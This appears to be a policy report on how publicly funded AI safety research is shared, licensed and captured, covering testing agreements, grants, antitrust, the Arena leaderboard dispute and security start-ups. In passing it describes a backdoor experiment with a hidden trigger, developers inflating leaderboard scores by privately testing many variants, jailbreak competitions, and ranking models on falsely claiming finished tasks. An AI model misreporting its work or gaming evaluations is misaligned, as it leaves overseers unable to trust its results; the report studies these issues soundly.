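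The British government's published memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all from 2025, are broad and voluntary, and they don't set out detailed terms for testing. Stan reported in September 2026 that the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested them (*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Kelly (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined, for the second time in a month, to submit a model (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI has a budget, staff and widely used software, but no legal right to see a model before release.

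### How US cooperative research agreements protect company data

Federal scientists who do research with a company often sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). The federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities but not money, while the company can contribute all four. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a CRADA. The 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were memoranda of understanding, so the CRADA rules may not apply to them.

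By law, the government must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that a company brings to a joint project, and this protection has no fixed end date. The agency may also keep a result produced by government scientists during the project confidential for a limited period, if it would have counted as a trade secret had the company supplied it. PolicyRisk's *Title 15, §3710a* gives the limit as five years, or up to 30 for some nuclear information.

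The first protection is reasonable, because a developer wouldn't share its weights without it. The second can delay a publicly funded result for a long time by AI standards. A finding from December 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, would only now be reaching the public. But the agency doesn't have to agree to the delay, so CAISI could refuse it for safety findings or limit it to a few months.

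The rules for inventions resemble Bayh–Dole. The laboratory can give its partner title to an invention or an exclusive licence, while the government keeps a licence for its own use and a power much like march-in, according to GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*. Unmet health or safety needs are again one ground for using that power, but here only in exceptional circumstances. No agency has ever used its march-in rights, so a developer shouldn't count on this power being used either.

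### Company money in public grants

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million. It says in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money doesn't influence the selection process and pays for more of the projects that had already passed expert review. It says it contributed because independent teams can test ideas that don't fit any company's plans. That reason is sensible, and a developer could control research more easily by hiring the researchers.

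The selection process offers some protection. The panel that reviews full proposals is separate from the AISI scientists who advise applicants, and a selection board makes the decisions. But AISI told applicants that certain funders might apply their own additional scoring methods, without naming them.

Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln among the project's expert advisers. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. He is well qualified, and AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review. A fund that takes company money should still publish who stepped aside from which decisions.

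Medical research gives some reason for caution. A 2017 Cochrane review of 75 drug and device studies found that company-sponsored studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. Those sponsors were usually testing their own products and often designed the trials. The Alignment Project's companies pay into a pool that a government institute runs, so any bias should be smaller. It would probably affect what researchers choose to study. An applicant who hopes for a job at OpenAI, or needs access to its models, may avoid a project that could embarrass the company.

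Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits at the launch, according to the UK government. Credits can be as useful as cash to a small team, but they may tie its software to one company's cloud. For-profit applicants may receive venture capital instead of a grant, in which case the investor takes a share of the company. AISI warned that these projects might face extra considerations about commercial or sensitive information. The ministry's template doesn't bind the other funders, so outsiders can't tell which publication terms apply to the companies' money. Every funder could publish its terms and a list of the projects it supports at almost no cost.

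### How much of the research companies do

Strauss and colleagues measured how far companies dominate the field. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author from any of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 of these papers as being about safety and reliability. They divided credit for each paper and its citations by authorship, so a company with two of four authors received half.

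| All generative AI research | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

The companies wrote about 30% of the papers and received about 60% of the citations. In safety and reliability research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. The companies' lead mostly disappears when papers are counted instead of citations, although Google DeepMind published more than any of the universities.

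These figures are based on citations, which measure attention, and papers about famous products get a lot of it. The sample makes companies look more dominant than they are because it leaves out universities outside the US, as well as the non-profits such as EleutherAI and public institutes such as AISI where much publicly funded safety work happens. But it also omits OpenAI's best-known paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations and would raise the company's total by nearly three-quarters.

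Strauss and colleagues also found that only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they probably missed some papers. Universities have particular difficulty studying these topics because the companies hold the records of how people use their products. The researchers propose tiered access, in which approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Publicly funded work on such risks is hard to do without something like this.

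Companies also seem to be publishing less. Strauss and colleagues found that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Part of the fall may be due to staff moving to product work, or to gaps in the study's database. But in April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. If other companies do the same, companies will still get ideas from universities but share fewer in return.

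### Should developers have to release small versions of their models?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose requiring every company that releases a frontier model to release a small "analog" of it within one to three months, so that outside researchers can study the analog without the company opening the main model. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters and would be trained first on the same data and then to imitate the large model. Researchers could develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the large model.

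The argument depends on methods carrying over between models of different sizes, and there is some evidence that they do. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made models misbehave, then found an adjustment to the internal activity of a model with 0.5 billion parameters that stopped the misbehaviour. When they translated the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and three billion parameters, misbehaviour fell from nearly 100% of attempts to under 5%. Anthropic applied sparse autoencoders across a much larger difference in size, from a tiny model to Claude 3 Sonnet, though it had to train new ones for the larger model.

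The proposal would require larger jumps in model size than those experiments tested. A model with three billion parameters is six times the size of one with 0.5 billion, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times the size of its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models. All four work at Martian, an AI company, and one led the experiment with the hidden trigger.

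Their cost estimate is also too low. They put the price of an eight-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, assuming 5,700 hours of processor time to train it from scratch. Meta reported using about 1.46 million hours for its eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and an analog trained on all of a frontier model's data would probably need a similar amount. At the same hourly price, that would cost about $18 million, which a frontier developer could afford but is almost 200 times the estimate.

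The licence also needs work, because Upadhyay and colleagues ask for a permissive one such as Apache 2.0 but would allow bans on military or surveillance use, which Apache 2.0 doesn't permit. Developers would also worry that rivals could use the analog to learn about their training data. A voluntary trial seems the best start, and Upadhyay and colleagues suggest one for the first year. Google's Gemma models already serve part of this purpose, as Gemma Scope shows. Only Google can fully test whether safety methods carry over from Gemma to its largest models, so a useful trial would require the company to publish the answer.

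### Sharing among rivals and the carmakers' patent pool

Developers could also share results with each other. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways they could collaborate, including testing each other's models, reporting accidents, pooling computing power and agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and both published the results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies, also runs an information-sharing arrangement, but Felstead found very few public details about how it works.

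American antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between rivals. Felstead is mainly concerned that companies might agree to limit output, fix prices, divide up markets or exchange commercially sensitive information. Companies that lose private antitrust suits may owe triple damages, so lawyers may advise a company against a safety project that is probably legal. Federal authorities had published guidelines on how they judged collaboration between competitors, but withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement.

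The American carmakers' case explains why officials are wary of safety as a justification. In the early 1950s the carmakers set up a joint research programme on smog, and in 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without royalties. Under this agreement, which looked generous, a company that invented a better device had to give it to its rivals for nothing. Few buyers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, and if one company fitted a device, regulators might require them all to fit one, so the carmakers were all better off if none of them went first.

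In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed to hold back pollution-control devices until they could all introduce them together. For example, they had allegedly tried to delay exhaust controls in California until the 1967 model year, although they could have fitted them to 1966 cars. They fitted them to 1966 cars after the state approved devices from independent manufacturers. The companies settled that autumn without admitting guilt. The court order, called a consent decree, barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential information about them. It also required them to license the pooled patents free of charge to anyone who asked.

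Free sharing was therefore part of both the problem and the remedy. The harm came from combining it with a private understanding about timing. In a similar case in 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement.

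AI safety measures have some of the same features. They cost money, they mostly protect people who aren't customers, and a company that shows one works may prompt a rule requiring it. The parallel is weaker for publicly funded research, because university researchers gain from publishing first and have no product to protect. A company that co-funds the project may still prefer that the result not be published.

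In a 2026 lawsuit, chatbot subscribers argued that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had in effect made an illegal pact by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Public statements alone are usually weak evidence of an agreement, so the plaintiffs will probably need proof of private contacts.

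In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better choice, because an exemption wide enough to cover a pause could also protect an arrangement like the carmakers'. Guidance could treat the exchange of test methods and results, which is much easier to defend, separately from agreements about when to release products.

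Publishing the results makes the defence even easier, because rivals outside the group get the same information as its members. Companies that take part in a publicly funded project could therefore agree from the start to publish anything they share with each other, except details that would help attackers.

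## Start-ups, exclusive licences and commercial capture

Researchers can also put a result into use by founding a company to sell it. A company can do work that grants rarely pay for, such as fixing faults, answering customers' questions and adapting a tool to each new model. Charging for that work isn't capture in itself. If a spin-out hosts a detector for a fee while the university's code stays online, customers are paying for convenience and nobody loses access to the code.

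### How one company gains control

An exclusive licence can cover a patent or unreleased code. Everyone else loses access as soon as the university and the licensee sign. In the US, march-in rights are a possible remedy if federal money paid for the invention.

A spin-out can close later versions of a tool without breaking any agreement, because a permissive licence on the first version doesn't oblige anyone to publish the second. The first version stays open, and users can keep developing it themselves if they have the money. When HashiCorp restricted its Terraform software in 2023, firms that depended on it set up an open copy, OpenTofu, within weeks. A safety tool with a few dozen academic users probably wouldn't attract that kind of support, and AI tools go out of date quickly.

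Hiring away a whole team transfers its know-how but not the legal rights to its work. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. A developer could hire a university's interpretability group for far less, leaving the group's code online with nobody to maintain it.

An acquisition moves the team, the code and any unpublished data together, and the buyer then decides what to release.

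A firm can also control a benchmark that the whole field cites. It doesn't need a patent, because developers will keep submitting models to a test whose results their customers read. The best-documented example began at a public university.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

Chatbot Arena started in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. The project became a company called LMArena in 2025 and later shortened its name to Arena.

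Little public money seems to have gone directly into Chatbot Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the project's main paper, lists no government research grant in its acknowledgements. The sponsors were mostly companies, including the venture capital firm a16z and Google's subsidiary Kaggle, along with a university in Abu Dhabi. Google, whose models the site ranked, also gave partial support. The project relied on Berkeley's researchers and on votes from volunteers.

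LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran the site before LMArena became a company, said it had shared users' votes and one million of their prompts. LMArena says it still releases some of its anonymised votes, with the prompts and the names of the competing models, but not full conversation logs. It also tells users that their conversations may be used in private evaluations with model providers. The old datasets remain public, but developers can now pay for more detailed information than outsiders get.

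Most of Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service that sells performance analysis to AI developers and other businesses. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, reported that annualised revenue had reached $100 million eight months after the service's launch. Customers pay by usage, without long subscriptions, so a developer that disliked its ranking could quickly cut its spending. Arena therefore has a financial reason to keep the companies it ranks happy, although nobody has shown that this changes the scores.

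The University of California also has a financial stake in LMArena. Its investment arm co-led the company's $100 million first round in 2025, according to LMArena, and its $150 million round in January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). A third round in October 2026 valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The university may earn far more from these shares than from licensing software, but a public university now benefits when an evaluator's customers spend more.

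### The leaderboard dispute

The main criticism of the site appeared in April 2025, around the time the company was forming. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of about two million contests involving 243 models and found that Meta had tested 27 unnamed versions on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. Developers didn't have to release every version they tested, so they could publish only the best score.

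Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result because each score is partly luck. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model, and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way. On average, the best copy would score about 20 points above the model's true level.

Singh and colleagues tried this on a small scale with their own models. Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

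LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, but a developer that can discard an unlucky score benefits from this kind of error. LMArena's better argument was that the boost from luck shrinks as new users vote on the released model. It estimated the boost at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would raise a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to about 52%.

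LMArena also objected that Singh and colleagues had arbitrarily chosen the spread of scores in a simulation where private testing added about 100 points. The objection seems fair, since their paper gives the gain as roughly 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage and roughly 50 points from testing 20 versions in another.

Private testing also shows a developer which version voters like best, and new votes can't remove that advantage. LMArena sees this as a way to help developers find their best models. But voters may prefer a friendly, well-formatted answer to a more accurate one. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customised to please voters, then released a different one. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and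 added the released model, which ranked far lower.

The two sides also disagreed about who gets the data, though their totals for open models are close. LMArena said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the contests and that its critics had put the figure at 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a separate 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, or 38.6% in total. The more useful finding is that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to it, while one whose model runs on another company's servers can often request only 20% of them.

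That data is valuable. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that the test has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the result might not carry over to the live site.

Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised. LMArena noted that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Still, the criticism led to changes. LMArena promised to say explicitly that any developer may test several versions, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model collected 2,000 fresh votes.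 Singh and colleagues had counted 205 models that quietly stopped appearing in contests, against 47 on the official list. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena records every retired model publicly.

LMArena did not accept the main recommendation, to publish every private score, saying that it publishes results only for models the public can use. Willison was disappointed by this defence because it didn't address developers trying many versions and keeping the one that scored highest.

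Most of the disputed testing took place while Arena was still a university project. Arena depended on developers for models and some of its money, so keeping the site at Berkeley would not by itself have prevented the problem.

### Selling tests to the companies that take them

In October 2026 Arena began ranking models on alignment. According to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, the ranking measures whether models act without being asked, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top, while Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena says the world needs a neutral third party for this work. Outsiders could more easily judge Arena's neutrality if it published how much each ranked developer pays it.

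In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2025) proposed a similar "Financial Incentive Statement", in which evaluators declare their business ties to developers. They were particularly worried about companies that sell training data and also rank the resulting models. In their experiment, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the staff of two such companies. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two copies' answers to 805 questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 51% of the time.

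The bias was therefore clear in only one of the two judges, and human staff might behave differently. Maini also worked for DatologyAI, which sells data services to AI developers, so he had a commercial interest in the subject.

Their real-world example was Scale AI, which ranked models from OpenAI and Cohere while both were its customers. They found no sign of bias in its rankings. But a company can lose its independence without being bought outright. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, and OpenAI and Google reportedly cut back their work with it. Four months earlier, the US government's AI safety institute had chosen Scale as an outside evaluator.

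The French government avoids this problem by running an arena itself. Its culture ministry and digital agency operate compar:IA, where people vote between two unnamed models much as they do on Arena. According to *compar:IA* (2026), the site had collected over 250,000 votes by February 2026, and the team releases its conversations and votes under open licences. Other researchers can therefore examine what voters reward. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) used 137,293 French votes on 116 models to study how formatting and length affect the results. Developers can train on this data too, but they all get the same access. Arena has collected more than 10 million votes, about 40 times as many, so it can rank similar models much more precisely.

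### Four security start-ups

Several companies that protect AI systems from attack also grew out of research or released open tools. Security companies bought three of the four listed below between August 2024 and September 2025.

| Company | Public research money | Open at first | Open later | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan (Carnegie Mellon) | DARPA and other federal funders supported a well-known paper by its founders | Code for attacking and protecting models | The early code; its strongest protected models are closed | AI developers and businesses |
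| Robust Intelligence (Harvard; Cisco bought it) | A founder had federal grants at Harvard, with no clear link to the product | Code for one attack method | The early code; the main product became part of a Cisco service | Cisco's business customers |
| Invariant Labs (ETH Zurich; Snyk bought it) | Swiss public funders supported some authors of its best-known test | The test, and code for checking AI agents | The test and much of the code | Snyk's business customers |
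| Lakera (Zurich; Check Point bought it) | Little sign of any | Some data on attacks | A new open test, built with AISI | Check Point's business customers |

None of these looks like a clear case of capture, because the early public work stayed available, but outsiders can't know how much the companies would have published if they had remained in universities. Open code can also be less useful than it looks. For example, Invariant's scanner for AI agents sent some of its checks to the company's server even before the sale.

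Gray Swan has the most obvious conflict of interest. Its co-founder Kolter advises the Alignment Project and sits on OpenAI's board, and OpenAI has used Gray Swan's platform to test its models. The company also runs public competitions to break AI systems, one of them supported by AISI. Gray Swan kept many of the successful attacks private so that developers couldn't train on them. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the company also sells protection against such attacks. A public body that helps pay for such a collection should get its own copy and the right to use it for testing.

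The other three sell mainly to businesses that use AI, so they depend less on the frontier developers. But a security company that writes a test can still favour its own product. Lakera published a comparison of tools for detecting malicious instructions, and its own tool came first. The test questions were private, so competitors had to trust the result or ask Lakera to test them.

### Venture capital in the Alignment Project

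Companies that apply to the Alignment Project may receive venture capital instead of a grant. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says the investment comes from private funders and is meant to speed up "commercial alignment solutions". The project's backers include the Safe AI Fund and Halcyon Futures, which both support start-ups in the field.

Subsidy law is probably one reason for the separate route. According to AISI, a business that sells goods or services could not apply if it had received more than £315,000 in certain government grants over three financial years. The Alignment Project's average grant is above that limit.

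Suppose an investor pays £500,000 for 10% of a start-up that builds monitoring software. If a larger company later buys the start-up for £50 million, the investor receives £5 million, ignoring any shares sold in between. The taxpayer receives nothing unless a public body also owns shares. The investor needs a sale like this, or a stock market listing, to make money, so it has reason to worry about anything that might put off a buyer, including a promise to keep future versions open.

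The public still contributes to these deals, because government staff screen the applications and AISI scientists help shortlisted applicants improve their proposals. In its answers to applicants, AISI doesn't say whether companies that take investment must give the same licence as grant recipients. A start-up could therefore receive public help without owing the government access to its product. AISI could make its help conditional on a licence to use the product for safety testing, which would be a small burden for most investors.

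University spin-outs may apply too. A team could develop a method with a grant, found a company with an exclusive licence to it, and then seek investment through the same programme.

### When a tool needs an exclusive licence

The best argument for exclusivity is that many research results are far from ready to use. Richard Jensen and Marie Thursby surveyed 62 American universities for a 2001 paper and found that over three-quarters of the inventions the universities had licensed were no more than a proof of concept or a laboratory prototype, and only 12% were ready for commercial use. Somebody has to pay for the remaining work, and a company may refuse if rivals can copy the finished product.

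Suppose a company must spend £5 million to turn a prototype into a working product, which would earn £8 million in total. With an exclusive licence, the company gains £3 million. Without one, a rival could wait, copy the finished product for £1 million and take half the earnings, leaving the first company with a £1 million loss. If both companies expect this, neither will develop the prototype under an open licence.

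Jeannette Colyvas and colleagues found a similar pattern in a 2002 study of 11 inventions from Columbia and Stanford. Exclusive rights seemed to matter most for early-stage inventions, and much less when companies could already use the result. Eleven cases are too few to settle the question, but the distinction is useful for AI safety.

Most safety methods need relatively little further development before others can use them. A frontier developer can try a new training method within weeks of reading the paper, and can adopt interpretability libraries and many tests just as quickly. Exclusive licences would keep other developers from using these methods and prompt little additional work. Funding the final code clean-up directly would usually cost less than the public would pay through a monopoly.

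Special hardware is a better fit for an exclusive licence. If a university designed a chip that could prove to an inspector which model ran on it, a company would have to pay for engineering, manufacturing and security testing before selling any, and a competitor could learn a lot from the finished product. A monitoring system for hospitals might also qualify if regulators required long trials, because the first company's results could make approval easier for later entrants.

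It is harder to decide whether services that screen messages for attacks need exclusive licences. Keeping them up to date is expensive, but companies can protect that investment in other ways. They collect private examples of attacks, and customers pay them to keep up with new ones. Arena has raised $450 million by controlling a popular site and its data, apparently without needing an exclusive licence to publicly funded research. Investors who say they need one for a similar service should have to explain why.

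A university should also consider who would hold the licence. An independent company with exclusive rights to a safety tool makes money by selling it to as many developers as possible. A frontier developer with the same rights might prefer not to sell it, because the tool gives it an advantage over its rivals. If the university chooses an independent company, the licence should lapse or become non-exclusive when a frontier developer buys that company. Otherwise the acquisition could give the developer the exclusive rights that the university had refused it.

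## What motivates people and institutions to produce safety research

Release duties, patent pledges and limits on exclusive licences reduce what someone can earn from a safety result. If earnings fell far enough, researchers might produce fewer results, leaving less to share. Several European countries came close to testing this when they moved ownership of academic inventions from professors to universities.

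### Norway's professors lose their inventions

Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers owned whatever they invented at work, under an exception to employment law called the professor's privilege. A reform that year let universities claim the inventions instead, and the large universities mostly gave inventors a third of the income.

Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, used records on Norwegian workers, firms and patents to compare university researchers with people outside universities, whose rights hadn't changed. This comparison helps separate the reform's effect from events that would have affected both groups, such as a recession or a change at the patent office. After the reform, university researchers started companies and patented inventions at about half the earlier rate. The companies and patents that remained also did worse on measures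 of quality, so the reform didn't just reduce the number of weak ideas.

Hvide and Jones also surveyed researchers, most of whom blamed the loss of their rights, according to the American Economic Association. Jones told the association that giving researchers more rights would bring more inventions to market. He did not recommend full ownership, because some research has no commercial value of its own but helps lead to later discoveries.

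Finland made the same change in 2007. *University invention and the abolishment of the professor's privilege in Finland* (2018) compares academic inventors with similar inventors elsewhere in the economy and reports that academic patenting fell by at least 29%. Researchers knew about the reform in advance, and the fall is 46% when the months after the announcement are counted as part of the reform.

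Other evidence suggests a smaller effect, or a different cause. *The impact of the abolishment of the professor's privilege* cites two descriptive studies of Norway. One found a drop in 2003 but attributed it to temporary inexperience and uncertainty. The other found that the share of patent filings with inventors from the Norwegian public sector fell by only about 1% between 1999–2003 and 2004–2008. Neither study had a comparison group, and both included researchers at public institutes, so they are weaker evidence than Hvide and Jones's. After Germany's reform, academics there filed fewer patents at home but more at the European Patent Office, where applicants tend to send their more valuable inventions.

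In 2000, Denmark ended the professor's privilege, which let academics own their inventions. Its academics still file more European patents per researcher than those of any country except Sweden, which kept the privilege, according to Marks & Clerk's *Nordic university patent filings*. Danish universities accounted for 4,394 European applications from 2000 to 2020 and Norwegian universities for 994, although the two countries have similar populations. The reform may have affected patenting in Norway, but ownership can't explain a gap that large.

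Universities may also have managed the inventions badly. Martinez and Sterzi, in *Giving universities the rights to academics' inventions has backfired*, report that later patents cited university patents much less in countries that ended the privilege. Universities there also renewed their patents less often and extended them to fewer countries. Patents that academics invented but companies owned became more important over the same period. Many universities had just opened technology transfer offices, and the staff were inexperienced. If poor management explains much of the decline, researchers may have had as many good ideas as before.

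Another possibility is that much of the change was in who formally owned the patents. *University patenting and the quest for technology transfer policy models in Europe* (2019), by the same two economists, concludes that the reforms seem mainly to have moved ownership from companies and individuals to public institutions. This fits their own data better than Norway's, where patenting by researchers fell.

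Norway's government later commissioned a review of researchers' incentives, *Insentiver for kommersialisering av forskning*, by Grünfeld, Teie and colleagues, including Hvide (2018). They found that commercial activity at the universities had hardly grown since the early 2000s, apart from a clear rise in the three or four years before the review. They attributed much of that rise to more public money for early development. A government that weakens ownership can therefore make up for some of the lost commercial activity by paying for the next stage of work.

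### Does a bigger royalty share help?

American universities keep the first claim on their researchers' inventions but pay inventors very different shares of the income. Lach and Schankerman (2006), in *Incentives and Invention in Universities*, used these differences to study whether money motivates academic inventors. They compared royalty rules at 102 universities with licensing income from 1991 to 1999, controlling for each university's size, quality and research funding.

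Universities that gave inventors a larger share of licence income earned more from licences, mostly because their inventions were more valuable. The number of inventions changed little. Lach and Schankerman thought that larger shares made researchers work harder on commercial projects and attracted productive researchers from other universities. They calculated that raising the share would increase the income kept by most private universities and about half of public ones, as long as competitors didn't respond. If a national rule raised the share everywhere at once, universities would lose the benefit of attracting researchers from competitors.

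Most of Lach and Schankerman's comparison was between different universities, because 37 of the 53 that answered their query had kept the same royalty rule throughout the decade. A university that pays inventors generously may also have better licensing staff or more enterprising researchers. Lach and Schankerman used earlier patenting to adjust for such differences but said that some might remain.

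Ouellette and Tutt (2020), in *How Do Patent Incentives Affect University Researchers?*, retested the earlier finding with 152 universities and more years of data, so they could track each university as its rules changed. Caltech, for example, raised inventors' share from 15% to 25% in 1994. The University of Washington cut inventors' share of initial revenue from 100% to a flat 33% in 2004, and a year later Iowa raised it from 25% to 100%. Ouellette and Tutt found no significant effect on invention reports, patent applications, patents or licensing income. Nor did the most active patenters clearly tend to move to universities that paid more. Ouellette and Tutt traced the earlier finding to coding errors.

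Their study is the better guide because it corrects the data and compares each university with itself. The result is also plausible because the typical payment is small. In Lach and Schankerman's data, a university's yearly licensing income was below $50,000 per reported invention in about 96% of cases. In those cases, an inventor with a 40% share would receive less than $20,000 on average, with most receiving nothing and a few becoming rich.

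The American and Norwegian findings are compatible. American inventors' shares ranged from about 20% to 68%, but the university controlled the invention in every case. Norwegian researchers lost control of their inventions as well as two-thirds of the income, and a researcher without control has to negotiate with the university before founding a company on the invention. The loss of control may have done more harm than the loss of income, though nobody can separate their effects in Norway because they happened together.

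The Norwegian review recommended raising the inventor's share from 33% to 49% and letting founders choose whether to license the invention, buy it outright or give the university a stake of no more than 10%. Ouellette and Tutt's result gives some reason to expect more from the second change than the first. They suggested that universities could keep more of the royalties and spend the money on research and education.

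### Patenting and publishing

Ownership could also do harm if researchers delayed or neglected papers in order to patent. *The Impact of Academic Patenting* (Azoulay, Ding and Stuart, 2009) followed 3,862 academic life scientists. Scientists who patent tend to be productive already, which would bias a simple comparison in favour of patenting. To correct for this, the study estimated how likely each scientist was to patent, given their record, and gave more weight to those whose behaviour their record didn't predict.

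Azoulay and colleagues found that scientists published more after they patented, and that the quality of their papers rose slightly if at all. They concluded that fears of patenting damaging public research were misplaced, but they also found signs that patenters moved towards questions of commercial interest. For safety research, that shift could matter more than the number of papers. A researcher who finds that banks will pay for a tool that catches chatbot errors may spend less time studying whether models deceive their testers, which few customers would pay for.

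### What safety researchers work for

These studies count patents, companies and licensing income, which most safety researchers are not trying to produce, so a fall in patenting would hardly be noticed in their field. A typical author wants credit for being first, and then a better job or some influence over how developers build their models.

Norwegian academics work for similar rewards even in fields where patents matter. Grünfeld and colleagues found that appointments, promotions, pay rises and stipends all depended on a researcher's publication list, and that none of the five universities they studied formally counted commercial work. A former Cornell engineering student who earned two patents during doctoral research wrote in JIPEL, a New York University law journal, that the prospect of a patent added no motivation beyond the wish to graduate.

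Publishing AI safety research also leads to jobs. Anthropic hired Hoagy Cunningham after his paper on sparse autoencoders, and a patent would probably not have helped him get the job. Researchers who want such jobs lose little from a duty to release code and may benefit, because others cite and use work whose code they can run.

Rules that delay or block a paper, such as a company's right to approve it, could discourage researchers, since a rival may publish first. So could a duty to release data immediately. Suppose a team spends a year labelling 20,000 examples of deceptive answers and plans three papers from them. If the funder makes the team publish the data with the first paper, a larger group could write the other two before the team does. A fixed delay of about six months for data that the first paper doesn't rely on would protect the team with little harm to others.

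Publicly funded safety research also selects for people willing to do it without much prospect of ownership. Stronger ownership rights might attract engineers who would rather found a company, but a survey of current grantees wouldn't include them.

### Universities and start-ups

A university's incentives depend on how it is funded. Norwegian universities receive performance-based money mainly for publications and teaching, and Grünfeld and colleagues found that England was the only country they reviewed with a clear financial reward for commercial work. Since most universities' technology transfer offices don't cover their own costs, losing the right to sell a safety tool would hardly change university budgets.

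Britain also rewards universities for research that people use. In its 2021 assessment of university research, which determines a large part of their public funding, the effect of research outside academia counted for 25% of the score. A university can claim that credit for a free tool as easily as for a licensed one, and a free tool probably has more users. Other countries could reward use in the same way without changing their ownership rules.

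Start-ups depend on ownership far more, since investors want something that competitors can't copy. The Norwegian evidence applies most directly to them. If funders want companies to maintain safety tools, founders need some control over what they build, though Arena shows that they don't necessarily need an exclusive licence.

### What frontier developers gain

A frontier developer gains from safety work when its product fails less often, customers trust it more or regulators leave it alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring method costs £2 million to develop and is worth £3 million to the developer. The company would build it without public help. But suppose half of that value comes from customers who choose this developer because its rivals are less safe. If the company had to publish the method, rivals would copy it and that half would disappear, leaving £1.5 million,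 which wouldn't cover the cost.

Requiring companies to publish all the safety research they pay for could lead them to do less of it. The same requirement for public grants wouldn't have this effect, because taxpayers have already covered the cost.

A developer whose safety research helps its rivals gets some of that benefit back, because a serious accident at one developer could lead governments to restrict them all. American nuclear utilities recognised this after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. This shared interest in safety is strongest for methods that prevent disasters and weak for everyday reliability, where one company's failure may send customers to another.

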